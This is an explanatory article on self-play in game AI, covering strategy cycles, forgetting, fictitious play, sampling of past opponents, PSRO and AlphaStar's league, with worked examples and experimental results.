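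They first proved that very long circles exist in Go. Their proof uses a huge family of programs, each with its own identification number. In the first 360 moves, Black fills one half of the board and White the other, and each encodes its number in the order it places its stones. There are enough possible orders to transmit about 1,000 bits. Both programs then look up the two numbers in a shared table that lists who should win, and the listed loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern, including a circle of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ players.

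No sensible player would behave like this. The proof shows that Go contains enormous cycles, but it doesn't show that a training run would ever enter one.

To examine the shape itself, Czarnecki and colleagues built about 2,000 players for each of eight small games, including Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, and 3×3 and 4×4 Go. The players were search programs that looked ahead by different amounts, each with 50 random seeds, and some tried to lose. For a ninth game, StarCraft II, they used the results of 900 players from AlphaStar's league.

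To measure the cycling, they computed a Nash equilibrium of the full payoff table, and the players in it formed the first cluster. They then removed those players and repeated the process on the rest until nobody was left. A cluster with many players means a lot of cycling at that level. The circle of A, B and C at 60 percent would form one cluster of three. The example with 70, 70 and 60 percent would give three clusters of one because C beats everyone, so this method would miss the cyclic half of those results.

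The clusters were largest at medium strength in all nine games, but in Blotto they kept growing as strength increased, because stronger play there requires mixing more strategies.

Czarnecki and colleagues then ran a simple learning process on the tables. It started with the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member of the population with the weakest player that beat the current members on average. With a population of one, this amounts to a gate against the current best. Small populations cycled in all nine games, while populations above a certain size reached the strongest players in almost every experiment. A population of one was enough in a game that follows the Elo formula exactly, but no population size was enough in the disc game.

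There are reasons to be cautious about this shape. Results from Go on a 4×4 board may not carry over to the full game. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that the StarCraft players came from a process that trained new players to beat the old ones, so the table of results reflects AlphaStar's training as well as the game. They also show that a random table has the same shape if each result is the difference between two players' strengths plus noise, and most players have middling strength. The bulge in the middle may therefore be partly due to most of the sampled players having middling strength.

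### Circles in human chess

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in games between people. They collected over a billion records from the websites Lichess and FICS, and sampled 120,000 Lichess games from each month. They treated each rating band as a single player and filled the payoff table with the average score of each band against each other band, giving both colours equal weight.

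They computed Nash clusters and counted cycles of three bands, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. To count the cycles, they made a matrix with a 1 wherever one band beat another and a 0 elsewhere, then cubed it. The diagonal gives the number of cycles through each band. Both measures peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700 in every year from 2013 to 2020 and on both sites, and fell towards the top and bottom ratings.

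This fits the spinning top, but the method weakens the evidence. Sanjaya and colleagues used the Elo formula to fill in scores for bands that had no games against each other, and scores predicted by Elo can't form a circle. Very high and very low bands probably have the most gaps, which would make both ends look more transitive than they are. The count also treats a band as the winner however small its lead. Neighbouring bands are almost equally strong, so random variation in their average scores can create circles that would disappear with more games. Averaging over a band also hides any circles among individual people.

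Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that the circles may explain why many people get stuck at ratings between 1300 and 1700, since a player there has to learn answers to many different styles. Most players are in that range, though, so getting stuck there may have simpler causes.

Bertrand and colleagues used individual players instead, and found much less cycling at the top. They took 4.7 million Lichess games in which a player rated at least 2400 faced one rated at least 2200. Their method gives each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency c, and predicts

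log-odds of i beating j = cᵢ · cⱼ · (uᵢ − uⱼ)

A consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. If such a formula with positive c captures the main pattern in the results, that pattern is transitive. Otherwise, it is a cyclic disc game.

Among pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, the main pattern in the results was fully transitive. It was less transitive in StarCraft II tournament results, even for pairs with more than 200 games. The chess result fits the narrow upper part of the spinning top, but it covers only the main pattern among strong players who often play each other, so smaller cycles could still exist. *JiangJun* (2023), a paper on a xiangqi (Chinese chess) program, applied the cycle measures to human games and found non-transitivity there too.

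### Why Go and chess programs managed without a league

Sanjaya and colleagues repeated the population experiment on their chess tables. It reached the strongest players only with populations of about 50 or more, and they concluded that large, diverse populations are necessary for training programs in games like chess. AlphaZero is a clear counterexample, since it became superhuman at chess with a single network playing itself.

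The experiment was much harsher than real training. It began with the weakest players and always chose the weakest one that qualified, which made it easy for new versions to win without getting stronger. In AlphaZero, the search steers training towards stronger play. In the terms Funes and Pujals use, the average step points upwards, so players can keep improving even if the game contains many circles.

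The rules of Go and chess also help prevent circles. Balduzzi and colleagues note that circles often arise in games with simultaneous moves or hidden information, such as rock-paper-scissors, poker and StarCraft, where an opponent can exploit any fixed habit. In Go and chess, both sides see the whole board and take turns, so there is a fixed way of playing that nobody can beat over a pair of games with colours swapped. A learner that gets close enough to perfect play leaves its rivals little to exploit.

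Czarnecki and colleagues attribute the difference between projects to where each one starts on the spinning top. Search, a well-designed network or practice on human games starts a program higher up, where there are fewer styles to cover, so it can use a simpler training method. They charted how much of the spinning top each famous system had to explore. But they inferred those ranges from the training methods, assuming that every project ended close to the best possible player, so the chart illustrates their explanation but can't confirm it.

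They also calculate the length of circle that their proof guarantees for tic-tac-toe, which drops rapidly as players search more deeply. This length is a lower limit, so longer circles might still exist among deep searchers, but the result supports the idea that search removes many of the players that make circles possible.

In Leela Zero's training, the newest network clearly beat the one from eleven promotions earlier, which would have been very unlikely if the promotions had simply gone round in a circle. Spight thought that transitivity roughly holds in both Go and chess. He had never heard of three Go players where the first could give the second a two-stone handicap, the second could give the third one, and the third could give the first one.

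However, a clean ranking among recent versions does not rule out a cycle. In the disc game, each player from twelve o'clock to five o'clock beats all the earlier ones in that range, although the game as a whole is purely cyclic. Checkpoints close together in training can form the same kind of ranking in any game where small changes to a player have small effects on its results. Finding a cycle requires comparing players that are far apart.

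Researchers are still studying cycles in training. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) recommends splitting games into disc games as a general framework for studying learning in two-player zero-sum games. In *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, Shi, Xie and Li (2025) report that changing opponents and noisy results can still cause cycles in coevolution, and they propose keeping certain individuals across generations as fixed points of comparison.

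Researchers have since found a circle in Go itself that includes superhuman programs. They trained attackers that beat such a program but lose to human amateurs, whom the program would easily beat. The program had trained against similar versions of itself that shared the same weakness, so its matches against earlier versions did not reveal this circle.

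## Why do self-play learners lose skills, and does playing past versions prevent it?

A self-play learner can start losing to opponents it used to beat, through either cycling or forgetting. In cycling, the learner adopts a strategy that beats its current opponent but loses to an older one. A rock-paper-scissors player who switches from paper to scissors now loses to rock, despite being no less capable. In forgetting, the network loses a skill because its training games no longer exercise it. Each training step adjusts the same parameters to fit recent games, and nothing preserves the values that an unused skill depends on.

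Practicing an old skill fixes forgetting if the network is large enough to hold both that skill and the new one. In rock-paper-scissors, practice doesn't stop a learner from cycling, because every move loses to another and only a mixture of all three is safe.

Forgetting and cycling can also cause each other. Suppose a Go program learns to answer an opening trap. Later versions stop setting the trap because it no longer works, so the answer disappears from the training games and the network gradually forgets it. The version that knew the answer beats the one that set the trap, and a later, generally better version beats the one that knew the answer. But the later version loses to the trap, so the three form a cycle that would not exist if the network had remembered the answer. Conversely, a learner that cycles through strategies goes for long periods without meeting some of them, and it gets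 worse at playing against those.

A gate against the current best detects neither problem. If the current best no longer sets the trap, the match doesn't test whether the candidate would fall for it. Gains elsewhere can also hide the loss of a skill that still matters in some games. Suppose a candidate wins 58 percent of ordinary games against the current best, but 4 percent of games depend on a skill it has lost, and it loses all of those. Its true win rate is still 55.7 percent, so AlphaGo Zero's gate would probably promote it.

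Forgetting can happen without any opponent. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small language model learned by reinforcement to answer questions using a search tool. The run lasted 500 steps, with a checkpoint every five. The last checkpoint solved 2,808 tasks, but 4,553 tasks, or 62 percent more, were each solved by at least three of the 100 checkpoints. Part of that gap may be luck. If each checkpoint independently has a 5 percent chance of solving a task, there is an 88 percent chance that at least three of them will solve it.

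### ELF OpenGo's ladders

The clearest record of a Go program gaining and losing a skill concerns ladders, which human beginners understand after a few examples. Whether a ladder works often depends on stones far from where it starts. Tian and colleagues collected 100 games with ladders from an online server for Go programs and took the decisive position from each. They added rotated and mirrored copies, then measured how often each checkpoint from ELF OpenGo's main run chose a wrong move.

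The error rate kept rising and falling throughout training. Ladder play generally improved while the learning rate stayed the same, got worse after each reduction in the rate, and then recovered. The network still made mistakes late in training. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move reduced them but did not eliminate them.

The network lost some of what it had learned, but lack of practice may not be the reason. The setbacks followed changes to the optimiser's settings, and there was no known change in how the opponents played. Tian and colleagues suspect that this type of network is poorly suited to ladders and memorises particular cases instead. Memorised cases would probably be easy to overwrite. The study does not report how often ladders occurred in the self-play games, so we can't test whether they had become too rare in training.

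ELF OpenGo's overall strength was unsteady too. Tian and colleagues played the checkpoints against three fixed versions of an earlier program. The weakest played like an advanced amateur, the second like a typical professional, and the third had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. The network matched the strongest version after about a million training steps and won 60 percent of games against it at the end. Its results varied widely during training, and lower learning rates did not steady them.

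A fixed opponent cannot adapt, so the swings must come from changes in the network or chance in the matches. They do not show whether the network had forgotten something or switched to a style that suited those opponents better. The ladder positions are more informative because they test one skill directly.

### Keeping old games

The simplest protection against forgetting is a longer replay buffer. It works well for programs that learn from search, because a good move in a position remains good no matter which version of the program reached it. Old games can therefore keep a skill in the training data after it stops appearing in new games.

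The buffer's protection is temporary. In ELF OpenGo's main run, each game stayed in the buffer for about 38,000 training steps. If ladders had disappeared from new games, the last examples would have left the buffer within 3 percent of the run. A buffer twice as large would keep them twice as long, but the average training game would come from an older and usually weaker network.

Other learning methods can hardly use old games. OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. The calculation assumes that the games come from a network very close to the current one. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that data several hours old often produced useless or destructive updates. In smaller controlled runs,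 delaying the data by about eight versions, or a few minutes of play, slowed training considerably. Using each piece of data two or three times could halve training speed.

Reusing old material can also harm training. In *Search Self-play* (2025), a proposer wrote questions for a solver. When the proposer wrote too few valid questions, the system could fill the gaps with old ones from a buffer, but the solver then risked overfitting to them. Training was most stable when the system periodically emptied the buffer.

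### The hall of fame

A project can also keep old players and make new ones play against them. In work on coevolution, Rosin and Belew (1997) called such a collection a hall of fame and tried it on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. The best player of each generation joins the hall, and later players earn their scores against members of the hall as well as their current rivals. A player that can no longer beat an old champion therefore scores worse.

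Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, tested how long such a memory should be. They used Core War, a game in which small programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. In each round, a language model proposed changes to warriors, and an evolutionary search kept those that did best in battles with the champions of the last K rounds. A warrior faced only the previous champion when K = 1, much as in a gate, and the last ten champions when K = 10.

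Kumar and colleagues ran the process from 96 different human-written warriors. Raising K from 1 to 10 reduced the number of three-way circles among the champions by 77 percent. The champions also became more general at every value of K, where generality is the share of 317 human-written warriors that a champion beats or ties with. So in this game, testing only against the previous champion (K = 1) produced more circles but didn't prevent improvement against outside opponents. The K = 1 runs did have some memory, though, because every round's search started with all the earlier champions in its collection.

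### Fictitious play

A hall of fame doesn't guarantee where training will end up, but fictitious play does in two-player zero-sum games. George Brown proposed the method in 1951, and Julia Robinson proved the same year that it converges in these games. In each round, the learner finds a best response, which is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. Here the opponent is the average of all past strategies, meaning that one of them is picked at random before each game.

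Take rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. The learner starts with rock. Paper is the best response to that, and it stays best in the next round, when the history contains one rock and one paper. After one rock and two papers, paper and scissors score equally well. If the learner keeps its present move in a tie, it plays paper once more and then switches to scissors. The first 31 rounds go as follows:

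| Rounds | Move | Rocks, papers and scissors so far | Best response to the average | Its gain per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 1, 0, 0 | paper | 1.00 |
| 2–4 | paper | 1, 3, 0 | scissors | 0.50 |
| 5–10 | scissors | 1, 3, 6 | rock | 0.30 |
| 11–19 | rock | 10, 3, 6 | paper | 0.21 |
| 20–31 | paper | 10, 15, 6 | scissors | 0.16 |

The last column shows the exploitability of the average, which is how much a best response wins against it. It falls towards zero as the average approaches one third of each move. The learner's latest move keeps cycling through the three moves, and an opponent who knew it would win every time. So the average of all the players is the useful result of fictitious play, and a project that keeps only the newest player loses the guarantee.

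In plain self-play, each version learns only to beat the one before it, so play would cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. It also plays the three moves equally often on average, but this matches the safe mixture only because the game is symmetrical. If rock earned two points for beating scissors, the safe mixture would play paper half the time. Fictitious play would move towards that mixture, while plain self-play would still play each move equally often.

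The method is slow, as the lengthening runs in the table show. In a large game every row would also take far more computation, because finding a best response means training a new player against the whole mixture. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, tested whether the extra effort is worthwhile. They used five games with hidden information, such as tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's moves, all small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Over 7,000 training runs, they compared seven learning methods. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method in each game, then repeated the best five with new random seeds.

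The method based on fictitious play sometimes matched ordinary self-play with PPO and similar algorithms, but usually did worse. Those algorithms limit the size of each update and reward unpredictable moves, which discourages a player from committing fully to one strategy. Playing past opponents is therefore not the only way to guard against cycling. Rudolph and colleagues do not consider the question settled. They tested only the original 2016 version of neural fictitious play, four of the five games were fairly similar, and every run stopped at 10 million steps.

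### Drawing opponents from the past

Most large projects use an approximation that needs less compute. They save checkpoints during training and draw one as the opponent for each game. The learner improves a little against that opponent instead of computing a full best response, and the project usually keeps the latest player rather than the average.

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, studied how far back in training to draw opponents from. When they trained two ant-like robots in a simulated race, each against the other's latest version, one became more skilled early in training and the other never caught up. Using older opponents made training more stable. They then trained humanoid and four-legged ant sumo wrestlers. At iteration v, the opponent came from a random iteration between δv and v, so δ = 1 uses only the latest version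 and δ = 0 samples from the whole history.

For each body, they trained one wrestler per setting and had the four play one another at many points in training, with 800 bouts per match. The average results were as follows, with draws making up the rest:

| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| latest version only (δ = 1) | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
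| last fifth of training (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| last half (δ = 0.5) | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| whole history (δ = 0) | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training against the latest version gave the fewest wins with both bodies. The best setting depended on the body, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that this is because the oldest opponents are more useful with one body than the other. An untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so its opponent learns nothing, while an untrained ant in a small ring is still hard to push out. With one wrestler per setting, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the humanoid's rise from 25 to 63 percent, although that rise also comes from single training runs.

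OpenAI Five played 80 percent of its training games against its latest parameters and 20 percent against past versions. Berner and colleagues wanted to avoid what they call strategy collapse, in which a player needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its immediate predecessor and forgets how to play against others. They chose the past opponents by a quality score q:

1. Every 10 iterations, the current version joins the pool with a score equal to the highest one there.
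2. The chance p of drawing a version is proportional to e^q.
3. If the learner beats the version it has drawn, that version's score falls by 0.01 / (N · p), where N is the size of the pool. If the learner loses, the score stays the same.

A win against a past version with an average chance of selection lowers that version's weight by about 1 percent. Dividing by p, the chance of selection, makes the reduction larger for versions that rarely come up, so their scores do not lag behind. Old versions soon became rare as opponents when the program was improving quickly, but a wide range of them came up when progress slowed. OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019, but Berner and colleagues report no comparison with a different split between current and past opponents, so the win does not show how much the past opponents helped.

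The same design is still in use. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) describes a system that picks the latest checkpoint as the opponent with probability p and otherwise picks an earlier one uniformly at random. Raising p makes the learner face the latest checkpoint more often but reduces the variety of its opponents.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *PillagerBench* (2025), a team of language-model agents played Minecraft against only an identical copy of itself for 20 episodes. In a scenario where success depends heavily on the opponent's strategy, the team's average margin against built-in opponents fell from 3 points ahead to 5.2 behind. In another, where opponents matter less, it improved from 8 points behind to 1.8 behind after 15 episodes. The experiment had only three repetitions, but the results fit the idea that playing a copy of oneself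 teaches general skills along with habits that work only against that opponent.

*ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) tested a broader mix of opponents in simulated badminton. Training began with opponents drawn mainly from the newest checkpoints, then split into two branches after 3 million steps. One branch kept choosing opponents the same way. The other drew 70 percent of its opponents from the longer history, favoring recent versions, and the rest from recent checkpoints and simple scripted players. Over five random seeds, the first branch stopped improving at about 3 million steps, while the second kept improving until 5 or 6 million.

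This is fairly good evidence for training against a longer history of past versions, but the broader mix also doubled the share of scripted opponents, from 5 to 10 percent. The ratings also came from matches against saved checkpoints, the kind of opponent the second branch had practised against. Even after training against past versions, some later versions still did badly against particular older styles.

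Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, found the opposite in a four-player card game. Each player trained for 320,000 games, a small budget, and then played 1,000 games against three rule-based opponents. Against the strongest opponent, a player trained by PPO against its current self won 43.5 percent of games, while one trained against earlier checkpoints won 40.6 percent. An average player would win 25 percent. Training against the current self also did better against two weaker kinds of opponent and with a second learning method.

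Patwa suggests that old checkpoints mostly make mistakes that the learner has already learned to punish. The evidence is weak, because each result comes from a single training run and a gap of 2.9 points is only about 1.3 standard errors. A simpler explanation may also be that the learner got less training data from games against past checkpoints. In current self-play, it occupied all four seats and collected training examples from each. If past checkpoints took the other three seats, it would have had about a quarter as many examples per game.

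*FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) tested this in a fighting game designed so that attacks and counters form circles. It compared players trained by ordinary self-play with players that also met past checkpoints, more often the ones they tended to lose to (a rule taken from AlphaStar). The players that had met past checkpoints did better in direct matches against similarly trained players. McDonald and colleagues then trained new opponents specifically to beat each finished player. Against these opponents, the players that had met past checkpoints were not significantly harder to exploit than those from ordinary self-play.

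### What old opponents cost and what they cannot teach

Games against much weaker opponents are mostly wasted, as *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) point out. Suppose a project has saved 100 checkpoints, each 50 Elo points stronger than the one before. The current version then wins at least 99 percent of its games against any checkpoint 16 or more steps back. If every training game used a past checkpoint chosen uniformly at random, 85 percent of games would be against such opponents. If only 20 percent of games use past opponents, as in OpenAI Five, the share falls to 17 percent. But each checkpoint then appears in one game in 500, which may be too seldom to preserve a skill that only one checkpoint tests.

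Playing past versions also preserves a learner's ability to beat old strategies, but not its ability to play them. In FootsiesGym, players can perform a powerful special attack by holding a button for 60 frames and releasing it with a direction. Random play produces this sequence about once in 100,000 attempts. One of the ordinary self-play methods briefly learned the attack and then lost it. Practice against a checkpoint from that period would have taught later versions to defend against the attack, but not necessarily to use it.

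Playing past versions also exposes a learner only to what those versions did. As the fighting-game players improved, they became so focused on reacting that they often failed to attack an opponent who stood still. The players trained with past checkpoints had the same problem. Even a large pool of active fighters gives little practice against a passive one.

The case missing from training can be ordinary operation. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) describes controllers trained against adversaries that tamper with their sensor readings. Under one of the training methods, the controller lost the ability to operate without interference after the eighth iteration. Projects can add some missing cases to training, as Ding did with scripted players, but only if they know which cases are missing.

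Bansal and colleagues found that even players trained against past versions of themselves could adapt too closely to one kind of opponent. After very long training, their wrestlers did well against familiar opponents but poorly against some trained from a different random seed. Training three wrestlers together, with opponents drawn from the present and past versions of all three, made the humanoid wrestler clearly stronger but made little difference for the ant wrestler.

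## How do leagues and populations replace the single best player?

A learner that trains only against its own past versions faces only the styles of play its training happened to produce. A league also contains players trained to beat the others. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, divide such systems into two nested loops. The inner loop trains a player against a pool of opponents, and the outer loop sets which opponents are in the pool and how often each appears. The pool contains only the current best player when there is a gate, and only the latest network in AlphaZero, which dropped the gate without adding a league.

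### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, gave a general recipe for the outer loop, which they called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). A policy is a complete way of playing, and an oracle is a procedure that finds a best response. In a two-player game with equal roles, the recipe is:

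1. Start with a population of one player.
2. Play every member against every other and enter the average results in a payoff table.
3. From the table, compute a mixture, which gives each member a probability. One option is the table's Nash equilibrium, as in Nash averaging.
4. Freeze the population and train a new player against opponents drawn from the mixture.
5. Add the new player, play the matches missing from the table and return to step 3.

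Because the opponents in step 4 do not change, any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do the training.

Lanctot and colleagues start with a player that moves at random. In rock-paper-scissors that is already the safe answer, so suppose the population starts with rock instead, and a win is worth one point and a loss minus one:

| Round | Population | Nash mixture | Best response | Its gain per game | Current best under a gate |
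|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | rock | paper | 1 | rock |
| 2 | rock, paper | paper | scissors | 1 | paper |
| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | one third each | any move | 0 | scissors |
| 4 | unchanged | unchanged | any move | 0 | rock |

For two rounds, both procedures train the same players. By round 3, the gate has kept only scissors, so rock beats it, replaces it and restarts the cycle. The population still contains rock and paper, and once scissors joins them, the solver finds a mixture that nothing beats. Fictitious play was still losing 0.16 points per game to a best response after 31 rounds.

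Rock-paper-scissors is the worst case, because the population has to include every strategy in the game. Often far fewer are enough. In the disc game, where players sit around a clock face and each beats those less than half a turn behind, the best response to twelve o'clock is three o'clock, and the best response to that is six o'clock. An even mixture of twelve and six breaks even against everyone on the disc, although the disc has infinitely many players. (A solver might put all the weight on six o'clock at this point, but then the next round adds nine o'clock, and after that every equilibrium is safe.)

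Several older methods differ from this recipe only in the mixture they use. Putting all the weight on the newest frozen player gives iterated best response, the method most similar to gating. Putting all the weight on the player still in training gives plain self-play, and weighting all frozen players equally gives fictitious play. Using the Nash equilibrium as the mixture gives double oracle, which is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium of the whole game if every best response is exact.

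Training only approximates a best response. If the training in step 4 misses a winning counter-strategy, the population looks safe when it isn't. Lanctot and colleagues also saw that in double oracle, a player trained only against an equilibrium may play badly in situations the equilibrium never reaches, so they gave every member of the population at least a small probability of being chosen as an opponent.

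Lanctot and colleagues tested PSRO in Leduc poker, a simplified game with a six-card deck, where they could calculate exploitability. At first, exploitability fell faster for PSRO and a quicker parallel version than for neural fictitious play, but both then levelled off, and fictitious play ended up less exploitable. They suggest that fictitious play learned a more accurate mixture of actions deep in each hand, whereas PSRO mixes only once, when it picks a player for the whole game. However, PSRO's players won more against a set of fixed opponents.

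"A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" reports an experiment in which pairs of players were trained many times on two-player laser tag, then matched with players from other runs. Ordinary learners scored 34 to 72 percent less with a player from another run than with their training partner, depending on the map. With the parallel version of PSRO, the full mixture of players lost 6 to 15 percent. On two of the three maps, the newest player on its own lost more than the mixture (15 and 27 percent, compared with 6 and 8), so choosing a single player at the end can give up part of what the population gained.

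The payoff table has Kⁿ entries for n players with K policies each, so filling it takes more computation as the population grows. Even in a two-player game, a population of 900 has about 400,000 pairings. Each best response may also have to learn the basics of the game from scratch. Researchers are still working on both problems, judging by the titles of *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026).

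### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a video game in which each side builds an economy and an army in real time and sees only part of the map. Players choose one of three races with different units. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained a network for each race to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games. These networks ranked above 84 percent of human players. A league of 12 learners then started from these networks and trained for 44 days.

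| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3, one per race | 3, one per race | 6, two per race |
| Purpose | become the final players | find weaknesses in the main agents | find weaknesses in the whole league |
| Opponents | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% special cases | current main agents, or past copies of them while the exploiter rarely wins | all past players |
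| A frozen copy joins the league | every 2 billion steps | after beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | after beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| Reset to the imitation network | never | every time a copy joins | one time in four when a copy joins |

The special cases are past main agents that the learner can no longer beat, and past main exploiters. If none of these is difficult for the main agent, it uses those games for self-play. Exploiters don't have to be good all-round players. A main exploiter may have only one strategy that beats the current main agents, but once a frozen copy of it is in the league, the main agents have to learn to counter that strategy. The reset then makes the exploiter start over and search for another weakness.

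This design still uses a win-rate threshold, but a player that passes it does not replace the current best player. An exploiter that passes joins the league as an opponent, while the players it has beaten stay and the main agents continue training. An exploiter that never passes still joins when it reaches its time limit, and main agents add copies of themselves on a fixed schedule, regardless of their performance.

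Exploiters may rarely have passed the 70 percent test before their time limit. At the reported speed of about 50,000 steps per second, 2 billion steps take 11 hours. If every learner had always waited for its time limit, the league would have gained about 1,000 players in 44 days. It gained almost 900, whereas frequent early passes would have pushed the total above 1,000.

### Choosing the hardest opponents

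Uniform sampling of past players wastes many games on opponents that the learner nearly always beats. AlphaStar instead uses prioritised fictitious self-play. If x is learner A's win rate against a past player B, the chance of choosing B is

P(B) = f(x) / (sum of f over all candidate opponents)

The usual weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, where a larger p concentrates the games more strongly on the hardest opponents. An alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents of about the learner's own strength. For a learner with four past opponents, the formulas give:

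| Learner's win rate | Uniform | (1 − x) | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 8% | 2% | 17% |
| 60% | 25% | 33% | 24% | 44% |
| 30% | 25% | 58% | 74% | 39% |

The advantage grows with the number of past players. With 100 saved checkpoints spaced 50 Elo points apart, the learner plays 85 percent of its games against opponents it almost always beats under uniform sampling, but only 2 percent under the weighting 1 − x. If the learner has forgotten how to play against one very old checkpoint and wins only 30 percent of games against it, that checkpoint is chosen in one game out of 100 under uniform sampling and in about one out of four under the weighted rule.

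Vinyals and colleagues describe the weighting as a smooth approximation of maximising the worst result, whereas uniform sampling maximises the average, which lets a learner ignore a rare exploit. But if a learner concentrates on the hardest opponents and almost always loses, it gets little information about what works. Struggling main agents, and main exploiters practising against past copies, therefore use the weighting x(1 − x) instead.

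### What each part of the league contributed

To test the parts separately, Vinyals and colleagues trained smaller leagues with one race, one map and 10 billion steps. They rated the main agents against a fixed set of 57 test players. Of these, 17 had learned to follow particular strategies, and the other 40 came from early in the full league's training.

| League | Rating of the main agents | Relative population performance |
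|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

Relative population performance compares whole leagues. Each league fields its Nash mixture of players, and the score is the expected result between the mixtures. By this measure the exploiters made an even bigger difference than the ratings suggest. (The ratings don't convert safely into win rates, because the two formulas that Vinyals and colleagues print for them disagree with each other and with the usual Elo scale.)

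There are two reasons to discount the gain somewhat. First, exploiters are extra learners. If the small leagues kept the proportions of the full one, the complete version trained four networks while the smallest trained one, and so used about four times as much computing. Second, 20 of the 57 test players were league exploiters, the kind of opponent that only the complete version had practised against.

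A second experiment compared ways of choosing opponents in leagues without exploiters. Here Vinyals and colleagues also recorded the learner's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training:

| Opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past players equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, favouring the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
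| Half current self, half past players, favouring the hardest | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play had almost as high a rating as the best method, but on average there was a past version that beat it more than half the time. A rating can hide this because it combines results against many opponents. If a player's win rate against one of 57 test players falls from 80 to 46 percent, its average win rate against all 57 drops by only 0.6 percentage points.

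The two measures also use different opponents. The learner that played all past versions equally had the lowest rating, but its lowest win rate against those versions was good, probably because they were weak too. The lowest win rate therefore measures forgetting rather than strength, so it has to be considered alongside the rating. Vinyals and colleagues did not report it for the leagues with exploiters.

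Most of the rating comes from self-play, in which the agent plays its current self. Adding self-play to training against prioritised past opponents raised the rating by 267 points. Adding those opponents to self-play raised it by only 21 points but prevented much of the forgetting.

Human data mattered more than any of this. Without it, the rating was 149 instead of 1,540. Random exploration almost never finds the long sequence of steps needed to build and use an air force, for example. A league can only select among and defend against strategies that one of its agents has already discovered.

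In the full league, the main agents showed little sign of cycling. Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three players in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first, each at least 70 percent of the time. About 3,000,000 of these cycles included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Main agents made up roughly a third of the league, so fewer such groups were possible, but this explains only a small part of the difference. About one in 40 groups with an exploiter formed a cycle, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 groups made up only of main agents.

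The Nash mixture over the whole league also put most of its weight on recent players. A copy of one main agent entered the mixture on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer players dominated it. If training had been cycling through the same strategies, old players would have kept returning to the mixture.

In an outside test, AlphaStar's three final main agents each played 30 games on the game's public server and ranked above 99.8 percent of rated players. Their accounts were anonymous, so the result measures strength against people who did not know their opponent. Vinyals and colleagues point out that it does not directly measure how well someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

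### Thirty players in Capture the Flag

A population can also work without any frozen players. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents together to play Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. In each game, two teams of two try to carry each other's flag home on a map that is either newly generated or drawn from a large collection. All teammates and opponents come from the current population.

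The matchmaking favours players of similar strength. It gives a player whom the agent would beat with probability p a weight proportional to

exp(−(p − 0.5)² / (2σ²)), with σ = 1/6

An even match is therefore about seven times as likely as one the agent would win 83 percent of the time. AlphaStar's x(1 − x) rule is similar, but it also applies to past players.

From time to time, the system uses two agents' Elo ratings to estimate how often one would beat the other. If the stronger agent would win often enough, the weaker one copies its network, its learning settings and the rewards it gives itself for events such as picking up a flag. The copied settings are sometimes changed at random, and the agent then trains for at least 1,000 games before any further change. Jaderberg and colleagues give a threshold of 70 percent. As printed, their rule would replace any agent with less than a 70 percent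 chance of winning, even the better of the two, but they probably meant that the stronger agent must have at least a 70 percent chance.

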